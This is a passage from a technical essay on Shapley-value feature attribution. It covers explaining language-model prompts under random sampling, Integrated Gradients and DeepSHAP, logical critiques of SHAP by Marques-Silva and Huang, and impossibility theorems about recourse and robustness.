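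A trained network similar to FastSHAP computed the token-level scores in 0.13 seconds per question, compared with 23 seconds for KernelSHAP with 1,500 coalitions. The resulting LPB scores correlated with KernelSHAP's at about 0.99. Most of the models received images that were at most 160 pixels on the longer side, so some errors may have come from poor visibility rather than a failure to use the image.

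### Turning a text into a number

If the possible answers are known in advance, the payoff can be the probability of one of them. Even then, the scores depend on which answer the analyst picks. Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, had a language model assign companies to sectors from short descriptions. One description was "The company is a leading AI lending marketplace", and the players were "AI" and "lending":

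| Words present | Probability of technology | Probability of finance |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| "AI" | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| "lending" | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| Both | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Shares of "AI" and "lending" | 0.545 and −0.225 | −0.31 and 0.48 |

Each word counts in favour of one sector and against the other. The words also interact. "Lending" raises the probability of finance by 0.66 without "AI" but by only 0.30 with it, and its share of 0.48 is the average of the two.

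Long answers need a different payoff, because the probability of any exact wording is tiny. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) converts each answer into an embedding and measures its similarity to the answer for the full prompt. This works for any text, but two answers can be similar in most respects and still differ on the point that matters, such as whether a patient has pneumonia. A person or another model can rate the answers on that point instead, but the scores then also depend on the judge's biases.

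### When the model samples its answer

Language models usually choose each word at random, according to probabilities that depend on the text so far. The same coalition can therefore have a different value each time the model runs. Naudot and colleagues examined which of the axioms still hold under this randomness.

Suppose a prompt consists of sentences a and b, and v is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model is always right with both sentences and always wrong with b alone or with neither. With a alone, it is right half the time. The expected value of a alone is therefore 1/2, so the shares should be 3/4 for a and 1/4 for b.

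A simple program calculates each share separately and calls the model whenever it needs a value, so it calls the model twice for the value of a alone, once for each share. If the model returns the right value the first time and the wrong one the second, the shares are 1 and 1/2, which add up to 1.5 instead of 1. Efficiency fails because the two values differ and therefore don't cancel in the total.

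Storing the first answer for each coalition and reusing it restores efficiency. The shares become 1 and 0 if the stored answer was right, and 1/2 and 1/2 if it was wrong. Both pairs have the correct total, but neither is close to 3/4 and 1/4. Naudot and colleagues warn that stored answers can make a model look less random than it is.

They find that symmetry and the null-player axiom hold even with fresh answers, but only in a weak sense. A sentence receives zero if it never changes a sampled value, but a sentence with no real effect will usually still receive a non-zero share because the sampled answers differ by chance. Storing answers doesn't prevent this, since the coalitions with and without the sentence have separate answers. With ten players and independent errors of standard deviation 0.1 in the stored values, an irrelevant player's share has a standard deviation of about 0.02.

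All the axioms hold for the expected values, and averaging several answers per coalition brings the shares closer to those values. For ten sentences, the simple program makes 10,240 calls, while storing answers reduces this to 1,024. An analyst could therefore store the average of ten answers per coalition using the same number of calls as the simple program. This makes the random errors about a third as large as with one stored answer per coalition. Reducing them to a tenth takes 100 answers per coalition, or about 100,000 calls.

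Setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most probable word, takes no extra calls but changes the game being explained. If a sentence raises the probability of a one-word answer from 55% to 95%, it gets no credit at temperature zero, because the model gives that answer either way. Fixing the random seed instead makes the explanation repeatable, but the explanation then describes only one of the model's possible responses. Commercial services may also return different answers despite identical settings.

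Naudot and colleagues compared several methods on prompts that asked a small OpenAI model to name a disease from a list of symptoms. The method using stored answers agreed most consistently with the simple program, but the simple program's scores are random, so agreeing with them doesn't establish accuracy. A faster method, which removed symptoms only within a sliding window of three, agreed less consistently. It can also miss redundancy, because no window removes both the first and last symptoms in a long list. If those two symptoms provide the same information, each may receive a score of zero.

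Repeating the calculation is practical when there are few players. Chen and Guo had GPT-5.2 rate, from 0 to 10, the risks described in the 2022 annual report of Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023. The players were the six headings of the report's 20-page section on risk, which form 64 coalitions, and the baseline was an empty text. Over 30 runs, the rating of the full section averaged 10.0. Credit risks received 4.04 of this (95% confidence interval 3.92 to 4.15), market and liquidity risks 2.75, three other headings about 1 each, and general risks 0.22.

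Chen and Guo consider these results reasonable, but the narrow intervals reflect only the model's randomness. The full section received the maximum rating of 10, so some headings may have added little only because the rating could go no higher. GPT-5.2 was also released after the collapse, so it may have recognised the bank. Credit risk received the largest share, although rising interest rates (a market risk) and a rush of withdrawals (a liquidity risk) were central to the bank's failure.

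### Scores for ambiguous phrases

*Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) introduces ShaQ, a method that avoids inconsistent values by calculating every coalition's payoff from the same pool of answers. The players are ambiguous phrases in a question, and a phrase is in a coalition if it has been clarified. The payoff is the expected fall in entropy, a measure of how much the model's answers vary.

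ShaQ uses language models to find the ambiguous phrases, write possible readings of each, answer the question under every combination of readings, and group answers that mean the same thing. To value a coalition, ShaQ averages the answer probabilities over the readings of the phrases that are still unclear. With this procedure, clarifying another phrase can never appear to increase the expected entropy, so no share is negative.

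Lee and colleagues give the example of a man in a suit who walks into a bank, followed by the question of whether he went to make a deposit. He may be a customer or a robber, and the bank may be a financial institution or a riverbank. Suppose all four combinations are equally likely and the answer is yes only for a customer at a financial institution. The entropy of the answer is then 0.81 bits. Clarifying one phrase leaves 0.5 bits on average, and clarifying both leaves none. Each phrase therefore removes 0.31 bits if clarified first and 0.5 if clarified second, so its share, the average of the two, is about 0.41 bits.

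One test of ShaQ is whether it gives ambiguous questions higher scores than clear ones. On the AmbiEnt benchmark, it ranked a random ambiguous question above a random clear one 78% of the time, compared with 59% for the best alternative. The difference on AmbigQA was smaller, at 66% to 61%. When GPT-5.4 mini wrote and grouped the AmbigQA answers instead of GPT-4, an existing method did slightly better than ShaQ, at 65% to 64%.

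ShaQ's score for a question is the sum of its shares. By efficiency, this sum is v(all), so any other efficient division would give the same result. As with LPB, the test therefore mostly supports the payoff. Lee and colleagues tested the individual scores more directly by having a language model act as a user and rewrite ambiguous questions. With ShaQ's feedback, entropy fell by 0.039 and the rewrites changed 5.5 words on average, compared with 0.033 and 6.5 words for the best alternative. The differences are small, and people might use the feedback differently than the model did.

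### Integrated Gradients

Most of the methods above need only the model's outputs. A neural network also provides gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each input changes, and one backward pass gives the gradients for all the inputs. Exact Shapley values are hard to compute for neural networks, so gradients are an attractive shortcut.

Integrated Gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced in 2017, moves in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x and averages the gradients along the way:

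IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

In the running example, f = 10 + 4a + 2b + 6ab, the gradient is 4 + 6b for a and 2 + 6a for b. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), a and b each average 0.5, so the gradients average 7 and 5. These are the Shapley values under the baseline value function. The calculation needs gradients at only a limited number of points, even for an image with thousands of pixels.

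Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can disagree, even with the same input and baseline. For f = a²b with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), the output is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise, so each feature has a Shapley value of 1/2. Integrated Gradients gives 2/3 to a and 1/3 to b.

This difference comes from another change of players. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley extended the Shapley value to games with infinitely many tiny players. Here, each player is a small step in one feature's change from baseline to input, and the steps from all features join in random order. With enough steps, every feature has completed about the same fraction of its change at any moment, so the process follows the straight line. A feature's Integrated Gradients score is the total for its steps. In a²b, a receives twice as much as b because it appears twice in the product.

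Integrated Gradients, like the baseline Shapley value, depends on the baseline. With a black baseline, for example, a black pixel always receives zero attribution because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero, even if the model recognises an object by its black colour.

Text creates a further problem because words aren't numbers. Integrated Gradients has to work on their embeddings, and a point halfway between two embeddings usually doesn't represent any word. Chen and Guo therefore prefer the baseline Shapley value. They want "strong" to receive more credit than "stable" if "strong" always makes a financial statement more positive, and they point out that embeddings may not preserve such relationships.

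### The approximation in DeepSHAP

DeepSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed together with KernelSHAP, passes credit backwards through a network one layer at a time. It compares each neuron's activity for the input with its activity for a background example, and averages the results over several background examples. It divides the credit exactly at a linear layer, but it replaces a non-linear neuron's response with a straight line between the neuron's background and actual activity.

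DeepSHAP's attributions can differ from the true Shapley values even for a single neuron, such as f = max(0, 2a + b − 1) with an input of (1, 1) and a background of (0, 0). The sum inside rises from −1 to 2, and the output rises from 0 to 2. DeepSHAP treats this as a line with a slope of 2/3, so it gives 2 × 2/3 = 4/3 to a and 2/3 to b. The true Shapley values are 3/2 and 1/2, because b alone has no effect while a alone raises the output to 1. The straight line ignores the range in which the neuron's output stays at 0. In a deep network, DeepSHAP repeats this approximation at every non-linear layer.

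Integrated Gradients also gives 4/3 and 2/3 here. DeepSHAP takes its rule for non-linear neurons from DeepLIFT, and Sarpong and Commey note that DeepLIFT approaches Integrated Gradients if one moves from the reference to the input in many small steps. They also cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Such low agreement doesn't show which method is wrong, since the methods may measure different things.

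### What happens inside the network

Shapley values for inputs depend only on the model's outputs for different coalitions, so two networks that always give the same outputs have the same Shapley values, however differently they work inside. Suppose two models complete the sentence "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". One might link "Dallas" and "capital" directly to "Austin", while the other first derives "Texas" from "Dallas" and then "Austin" from "Texas" and "capital". If both models give the same outputs for every combination of missing words, Shapley values for the input words cannot distinguish them.

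Methods that trace a network's internal computation can distinguish these cases. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that a Claude model represented Texas internally while completing this sentence. When they replaced that representation with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". "Texas" isn't in the prompt, so it can't be a player in a game whose players are the prompt's words.

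The players can also be parts of the network. In *Neuron Shapley* (2020), Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou treated the filters of an image classifier as players and its accuracy as the payoff. A filter is a set of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different positions in an image. Removing only the 30 highest-scoring filters destroyed the classifier's accuracy. Butler and colleagues similarly treated attention heads as players when they tested ProxySPEX.

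Such scores identify parts that matter, but not what those parts compute or how they are connected. They also have the same weaknesses as scores for inputs. Two filters that do the same job share the credit, and removing many filters puts the rest of the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. Naudot and colleagues suggest treating a language model's written reasoning steps as players, but this would measure how the written text affects the answer, and the model's internal computation may differ from that text.

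Researchers should explain the same outputs with several groupings of players and several ways of removing them, and report which conclusions stay the same. They should also build networks whose internal computation is known and test how much of it people can recover from input scores, from neuron scores and from tracing. For models that sample their answers, these comparisons should use equal numbers of model calls and include inputs known to have no effect.

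## Non-zero scores for logically irrelevant features

Sampling error and dependence between features explain many odd SHAP values, but not all. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) computed exact Shapley values for small classifiers with independent features. Some features that made no difference to a prediction still received non-zero scores, and some that did make a difference received zero. Their calculations are correct, but whether the results count against SHAP depends on what its scores are supposed to measure.

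### Sufficient reasons

Huang and Marques-Silva use logic to define relevance. A sufficient reason, which they call an abductive explanation, is a set of features whose observed values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. The set must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller subset of it gives the same guarantee. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. For "x OR y" with both inputs at 1, each input alone is a sufficient reason, so both are relevant.

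Relevance also determines which features someone might have to change to get a different prediction. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that a feature is relevant if and only if it belongs to at least one set of changes that alters the prediction and contains no superfluous changes.

### The honours student

*Explainability is Not a Game*, which Marques-Silva and Huang published in Communications of the ACM in 2024, has an example about a college that predicts how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. The model uses three features and gives these outputs:

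| Household and field | Not an honours student | Honours student |
|---|---|---|
| Non-urban, humanities | 0 | 1 |
| Non-urban, arts | 4 | 1 |
| Non-urban, sciences | 0 | 1 |
| Urban, humanities | 0 | 1 |
| Urban, arts | 7 | 1 |
| Urban, sciences | 0 | 1 |

For an honours student from an urban household who studies sciences, the model predicts one activity. Honours status alone guarantees this prediction, but household and field together don't, because the same student without honours would get a prediction of 0. Honours status is therefore the only sufficient reason, and the other two features are irrelevant.

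To compute the Shapley values, the article treats all 12 combinations as equally likely. The features are then independent, so the interventional and conditional value functions agree. The average output is 17/12 if no feature is known, 5/3 if only the household is known, 1/2 if only the field is known, and 1/2 if both are known. If honours status is known, the output is always 1.

Honours status thus changes the average by −5/12 if it joins first, by −2/3 if it joins after household alone, and by +1/2 if it joins after field alone or after both. With the usual weights, its share is

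1/3 × (−5/12) + 1/6 × (−2/3) + 1/6 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 0.

Household receives a score of 1/12 and field receives −1/2. The only feature logically relevant to this prediction has the smallest absolute score.

The ranking also depends on predictions for quite different students. If the model returned 2 and 3 instead of 4 and 7 for arts students without honours, the shares would be about 0.28 for honours status, 0.03 for household and −0.22 for field. Honours status would move from last place to first, even though the predictions for honours students had not changed.

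### Does importance mean relevance?

The critics' argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An importance score should follow logical relevance. Irrelevant features should score zero, and relevant features should score more than irrelevant ones in absolute terms.
2. Exact SHAP values can reverse this order.
3. SHAP values can therefore mislead people about which features are important.

The student example proves the second premise, so the dispute is about the first. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) supports the first premise by appealing to Occam's razor. If a set of features explains a prediction without an irrelevant feature, there is no reason to prefer a larger set that includes it. The critics also point out that an irrelevant feature can take any value without affecting the prediction, as long as the features in a sufficient reason stay fixed.

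A defender of SHAP can reply that the scores measure something other than logical relevance. They divide the difference between this prediction and the average one, 1 − 17/12 = −5/12, among the features. Learning that a student studies sciences rules out the arts students with 4 or 7 activities, which lowers the expected number. Learning that a student has honours lowers the expected number if nothing else is known but raises it for a science student. These two effects of honours happen to cancel, so zero is their correct weighted average.

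The null-player axiom allows field of study a non-zero score, so it doesn't prove the critics right. Štrumbelj and Kononenko wrote that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" receives zero, which could be read as referring to the prediction for this particular student. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives a stricter condition, which guarantees a zero score only if changing the feature never alters the output for any input. Field of study doesn't meet that condition, because it alters the output for students without honours.

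This reply explains the scores, but the scores still don't explain well why this student's prediction is 1. The simplest correct explanation is that she is an honours student, and nobody could infer this from a score of zero. The example therefore refutes the common reading that a zero score means a feature played no part.

Logical relevance also has a weakness, because it ignores how likely the exceptions are. Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant has an adequate income and isn't on a sanctions list. Half of all applicants have an adequate income, 99.9% are not on the list, and the two features are independent. For an approved applicant, the only sufficient reason contains both features, so both are relevant. The SHAP values are about 0.4998 for income and 0.0008 for the list. The first premise is reasonable for someone who wants to know what guaranteed the approval, because that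 person needs both features. It isn't reasonable for someone who wants to know what set this applicant apart from others, because that person would learn more from the SHAP values.

### How often the order reverses

The reversal also occurs in classifiers that only return 0 or 1. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023), an earlier version of the Communications article, gives an example with four binary features. The classifier returns 1 only if the first feature is 0 and exactly one of the others is 1. When all four are 0, the output is 0, and the only sufficient reason consists of the last three features, so the first is irrelevant. Yet the first feature scores 0.172, while each of the others scores −0.120.

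One partial defence of the scores is based on their signs. Learning that the first feature is 0 doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8, so a positive score makes sense, and the features that bring the output back to 0 have negative scores. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this defence because the first feature has no role in producing or changing the prediction. They also found reversals in which both scores have the same sign.

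To measure how common these problems are, they examined all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features, with every possible input:

| Problem | Functions with at least one case |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one | 61.72% |
| The same, with both scores of the same sign | 11.65% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.90% |
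| An irrelevant feature has the largest score of all | 1.90% |

These percentages overstate how often reversals affect individual predictions, because a function counts if any of its 16 inputs has the problem. An irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one in 105,184 cases across more than a million predictions, so at most about one prediction in ten was affected. An irrelevant feature had the largest score in about 0.16% of predictions. Most of these functions also resemble random tables of zeros and ones, and trained models may be more regular.

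Huang and Marques-Silva later found similar problems in publicly available decision trees. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) gives counterexamples in which the model's output changes only gradually with the input, so abrupt jumps between classes don't explain the problem. These results show that reversals can occur in many kinds of model, but not how often they affect typical predictions.

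### Scores built from sufficient reasons

A prediction can have many sufficient reasons, and any one of them may leave out important features. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) combines these reasons into one score per feature. In the paper's example, a bank approves a loan if the applicant is over 20 and wants it for education, or has a credit score above 700, or has more than 50,000 in the bank. An applicant who meets all these conditions has three sufficient reasons: age together with purpose, credit score alone, and bank balance alone.

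Three proposed scores are computed from sufficient reasons. The Holler-Packel index counts the sufficient reasons that contain a feature. The Deegan-Packel index gives each of those reasons a weight of one divided by its size and adds up the weights. The responsibility index is one divided by the size of the smallest reason that contains the feature. The first two come from the study of voting power and the third from work on causation.

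Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, keep the Shapley value and replace the value function. In their game, v(S) is 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. A feature's score is then the proportion of joining orders in which it completes the guarantee. For the loan applicant, the four methods give:

| Score | Age | Purpose | Credit score | Bank balance |
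|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holler-Packel | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deegan-Packel | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of the new game | 1/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 5/12 |

Only the last row divides a fixed total of 1. The Holler-Packel index gives all four features the same score, although credit score is enough by itself and age is not. Biradar and colleagues prove that each of their indices is the only one that satisfies a particular list of axioms, but every list requires irrelevant features to score zero. The proofs therefore assume part of the critics' first premise and can't be used to support it.

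Létoffé and colleagues prove that a feature's score in their game is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. The honours student's scores become 1 for honours status and 0 for the other two features. Létoffé and colleagues also try a milder change, in which v(S) is the probability that the prediction stays the same when the features in S are fixed. With this change, honours status scores 1/2 and the other two features score 0.

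The milder version amounts to applying ordinary SHAP to the question of whether the model predicts this class. On six small decision trees with several classes, the standard SHAP software ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of 112 inputs, and the milder version never did. Much of the misranking in such examples therefore comes from averaging class numbers, and analysts can avoid it by explaining the probability of the predicted class. This doesn't help with classifiers that return only 0 or 1, where the earlier counterexamples still hold.

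The stricter game discards information about the size of each feature's contribution. When the output is a number, the analyst must choose a tolerance, which is the largest change that still counts as the same prediction. Take the earlier model f = 100a + b, with both inputs at 1 and each able to be 0 or 1. If the tolerance is 0.5, only a and b together guarantee the prediction, so each scores 1/2. If the tolerance is 1, fixing a is enough, so a scores 1 and b scores 0. Ordinary Shapley values show that a contributes 100 times as much as b, but neither of these results does. The new scores are better for identifying which features guarantee a prediction than for measuring how much each feature adds to it.

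### Checking a guarantee in a large model

To show that a set of features is sufficient, a program must verify that no combination of values for the other features would change the prediction. This is easy for a small table and manageable for some decision trees, but hard for most commonly used models. Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing their scores is NP-hard even for a class of logical circuits whose ordinary Shapley values are easy to compute.

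*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) therefore introduced nuSHAP, which checks sufficiency only against a sample of inputs. A set of features passes if every sampled row that agrees with the input on those features also has the same prediction. The program estimates the Shapley values by sampling orders in which features join the set, with a target error of at most 0.0015 at a probability of 98.5%. In the worst case, that takes about 660,000 orders. With 50 features, a binary search can find the feature that makes the set sufficient in about six checks per order, so the program would need nearly four million checks. If each check took a second of formal reasoning about the model, one explanation would take about a month and a half.

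Using a sample makes the checks fast but weakens the guarantee. If no sampled row with a different prediction shares any of the input's values, each feature alone passes the check and all features receive equal scores. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same sparse-data problem in conditional Shapley values, and Marques-Silva and colleagues reduce it in the same way, by treating similar values as equal.

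The disagreement about unused features also arises when choosing a sample. In the earlier example, the model returns x1, and x2 is always a copy of x1. If we treat all four combinations of values as possible, x2 is irrelevant. In a sample of real rows, x2 = 1 always occurs with an output of 1, so x2 counts as a sufficient reason and both features score 1/2.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, compare the top five features according to nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 datasets. Their overlap measure is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for rankings with nothing in common. When they ranked SHAP values from highest to lowest, the average overlap was 0.84 on iris flower data with four features, 0.05 on insurance data with 85 features, and about zero on images of handwritten digits. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation between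 the two methods, and want researchers to reassess the most significant findings that rest on SHAP. The results show that the methods often disagree on larger problems, but methods that measure different quantities would disagree even if both worked perfectly. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the new value function from errors caused by the sample.

For language models, even a perfect check might not be very informative. If the words outside a set can be anything, they could include an instruction to give a different answer. A sufficient reason might then have to contain nearly the whole prompt, making almost every word relevant. Biradar and colleagues mention probabilistic versions of the guarantee, which allow some exceptions so that the sets can be smaller. In the sanctions example, income alone would be a sufficient reason at a threshold of 99%.

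Researchers should measure how often SHAP reverses the logical order in trained models on typical inputs, both when every combination of features is possible and when only realistic ones are. They should also test how the scores change as the required guarantee falls from 100% to 99% or 95%, and whether people answer questions about a prediction more accurately with these scores or with ordinary SHAP values.

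## Whether a score predicts the effect of changing a feature

A positive score does not necessarily mean that raising the feature will raise the output, though people often read it that way. Kumar and colleagues show this with a model of one feature, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a standard normal distribution. The model's average output is 0, and a person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so the feature's score is +2. Because the score is positive and 1 is above average, this person might raise x further, hoping for a higher output. But 2 is the model's maximum, so any change to x lowers the output.

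With one feature, there are no interactions to split and no orders to average over, so the limitations described earlier do not apply. The score is the output minus the average output, and it has no fixed relationship to the slope. At both x = 0 and x = 2, the output is 1 and the score is +1, but a small increase in x raises the output at x = 0 and lowers it at x = 2.

Even in a linear model, a reader can't tell from the sign of a feature's score alone whether raising the feature would raise or lower the output. The score is the slope multiplied by the feature's distance from its average, so a positive score means a positive slope if the feature's value is above average and a negative slope if it is below.

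### The reader's question as a hypothesis test

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask how well anyone could answer such questions from the scores. Suppose a loan applicant wants to know whether the output rises or falls as one feature increases within a certain range around its present value. The null hypothesis is that it rises and the alternative is that it falls. The applicant looks at the scores and applies some rule, possibly a random one, to decide whether to reject the null hypothesis. Two numbers measure how good the rule is:

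- Specificity is the lowest probability of correctly keeping the null hypothesis, over all the models for which it is true.
- Sensitivity is the lowest probability of correctly rejecting the null hypothesis, over all the models for which the alternative is true.

An applicant who ignores the scores and tosses a coin has a sensitivity and a specificity of 1/2 each. One who always rejects has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. In both cases, sensitivity and specificity add up to 1.

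The theorem covers attribution methods that are efficient (Bilodeau and colleagues call them complete) and linear. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of one function per feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Interventional Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem doesn't apply to conditional Shapley values, which are generally not linear when features are dependent. For example, the copied bit received credit from a model that ignores it.

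There are also two assumptions. The first is that the feature can take values outside the range in question and the baseline includes some of them. A single row of training data outside the range is enough. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question inside the range with straight-line segments outside it. Reasonably large neural networks meet this condition.

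Under these assumptions, specificity plus sensitivity cannot exceed 1, whatever rule the reader applies to the scores.

A small example shows why. An applicant earns 50 (in thousands) and wants to know what would happen at incomes between 40 and 60. The baseline income is 20, and both of these models follow straight lines between the incomes listed:

| Income | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (baseline) | 30 | 30 |
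| 40 | 40 | 60 |
| 50 (applicant) | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 60 | 40 |

Income scores 50 − 30 = 20 in both models, but a raise would help the applicant in model A and hurt the applicant in model B. Suppose a rule uses only the score and, when it is 20, rejects the claim that a raise would help with probability q. The rule is then right about model A with probability 1 − q and about model B with probability q. These probabilities add up to 1, so for at least one of the models the rule is right with probability at most 1/2.

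The score can also change while the effect of changing the feature near the input stays the same. If model A returned 70 instead of 30 at an income of 20, its score would be −20, although its output for incomes between 40 and 60 would not have changed. Bilodeau and colleagues use the same method in their general proof. For any behaviour near the input and any score, they construct a model with both by adjusting the output far from the input.

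This guarantee concerns the worst case over a rich class of models. A rule that gave the right answer for 99% of the networks people train could still have a specificity and sensitivity that sum to 1 or less, because a few contrived models could lower both. The theorem therefore shows that the scores alone can't justify the inference, but not how often the inference is wrong.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the point to a 2021 study of cancer trials, in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's estimated benefit. The theorem may not strictly cover this case, because its proof needs features with more than a few values and a criterion has only two, applied or dropped. The inference is still unsafe, because effects that cancel out can also produce a score of zero, as they did for the honours student.

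### How often the inference fails

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether the problem is limited to contrived models by studying the simple family f(x) = axⁿ − x, where n is fixed and at least 2 and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, the score and the slope have opposite signs with a probability between 1/4 and 1/2. Suppose n = 2 and the baseline values average zero, with squares that average 0.75. If a = 1, the slope is +1, but the output is 0 and the average output is 0.75, so the score is −0.75. The signs disagree whenever a is between 0.5 and 4, which has a probability of about 31%.

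The result depends on the baseline averaging zero or close to it, a condition the paper's main statement omits. With a single baseline of 0.9, the signs would disagree less than 1% of the time, because the score would measure how the output changes over a short step next to the input.

The experiments used five tabular and three image datasets, with ten neural networks trained on each from different random seeds. They changed one feature at a time, by up to 10% of its range in either direction, on 20 test inputs per dataset. They then tested whether the scores could be used to predict two things. The first, which matters for recourse (advice on how to get a better outcome), was whether raising the feature gives a higher average output than lowering it. The second, which matters for detecting spurious features such as a watermark on an X-ray, was whether the output is unusually sensitive to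 the feature.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, no method was much better than guessing. Gradients have an advantage because both questions concern changes near the input, and gradients directly measure the effect of a very small change.

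These experiments are weaker evidence against SHAP than they seem, because the rule for recourse checked only whether a score exceeded some threshold, not whether the feature was above or below its average. For a linear model with symmetric data, this rule would do no better than chance, even though dividing each score by the feature's distance from its average would give the exact slope. The problem may also explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its average. No value is below the minimum, so with that baseline a linear model's scores always have the same sign as its slopes. The experiments do show that the common reading of the sign fails on trained networks, but not that the scores lack the information needed to predict the effect of changing a feature.

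*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested a more flexible use of the scores. A judge saw the features and SHAP values behind a forecast, then predicted whether changing influential features would make the forecast higher, lower or about the same. The judge was right 53% of the time. Choosing at random would have been right 33% of the time, and always answering "higher" would have been right 47% of the time, because that was the true answer in 28 of the 60 cases. With a written explanation added, the judge was right 58% of the time, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The judge always saw the SHAP values, so the experiment can't show how much they helped.

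### Useful advice and stable advice

An applicant looking for recourse needs scores that point towards a better outcome. People also often want explanations to be robust, so that two nearly identical applicants don't receive completely different advice. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that no attribution method can always provide recourse and be robust.

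Attribution scores can be treated as a suggested change to the input, where a positive score means "raise this feature" and a negative score means "lower it". The scores provide recourse if moving in the suggested direction can achieve the user's goal within the distance the user can move. They are robust if they change continuously with the input. For almost any goal that depends only on the model's outputs, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method has both properties.

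Suppose f(x) = x² and users can change x by up to 2 to raise the output by at least 1. Moving right by 2 adds 4x + 4, which is enough if x is at least −0.75. By symmetry, moving left by 2 is enough if x is at most 0.75. For the sign of the score to show users which way to move, it must therefore be negative below −0.75 and positive above 0.75. If the score changes continuously, it must be zero somewhere in between, where it gives no direction even though moving either way would work.

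The theorem covers every attribution method and also explanations that name a nearby input with a better outcome. However, it guarantees a failure only for some inputs near the point where the best direction switches. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies at any input, but only to methods that are both efficient and linear.

Fokkema and colleagues also simulate a photo checker, inspired by van Erven's trouble getting a photo accepted for a Dutch transport card. The checker rejects a photo if the person and the background are too similar in brightness. For one rejected photo, SHAP, LIME and the gradient methods all produced flat attribution maps, although darkening the background would have got the photo accepted.

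The easiest solution is to allow more than one set of scores. For x², an explanation could list both directions, and the list would not need to pass through zero. If an explanation can give only one piece of advice, Fokkema and colleagues would prioritize recourse over robustness, which seems right for someone who needs to act on that advice.

### What if the model is simple?

One could reply to these theorems that trained models are much more regular than the proofs allow. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) examine how regular a model has to be for an explanation to be informative. They start with all the models in a class that give the observed prediction, then keep only those that also give the observed explanation. The explanation is informative if this reduces the ways the model could behave on a random sample of other inputs.

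For decision trees of unlimited depth, interventional Shapley values are never informative. A score depends only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the input being explained. A deep enough tree can produce any outputs on a finite sample by using leaves too small to contain any inputs that share such a value, and it can adjust its output elsewhere to keep the average the same. The scores therefore don't limit what the tree could output on the sample, even if they cover any finite number of predictions.

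The result holds even for generalised additive models built from such trees, although Shapley values recover each feature's contribution exactly in these models. If the model's output can jump between ages 43 and 44, knowing that an age of 43 contributes −0.2 reveals nothing about an age of 44.

If the trees have a maximum depth, the scores become informative, because a tree with K levels of splits can have at most 2ᴷ different outputs. This is a weak sense of "informative", since the scores only have to rule out one pattern of behaviour. The proof also uses samples of more than 2ᴷ inputs, which is over a million for a depth of 20. Günther and colleagues regard informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

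Their standard also requires certainty. They accept that uninformative explanations can still be useful for exploring data or finding bugs, where an occasional mistake does little harm. A reader who knew from experience that the scores give the right direction in 90% of similar cases could reasonably use them without a guarantee. The paper leaves this probabilistic argument to future research. Until someone makes it, users who rely on the claim that real models are simple have to check that it holds for their own model.

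Shapley values can also be correct answers to other questions. In the opening example, the score of +2 correctly gives the difference between the person's output and the average. Kumar and colleagues describe this as an answer to "why this output rather than the average one?", but add that the average may be an output nobody gets. The theorems are about what happens when a feature changes, so they are not an objection to this use.

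### Asking the model directly

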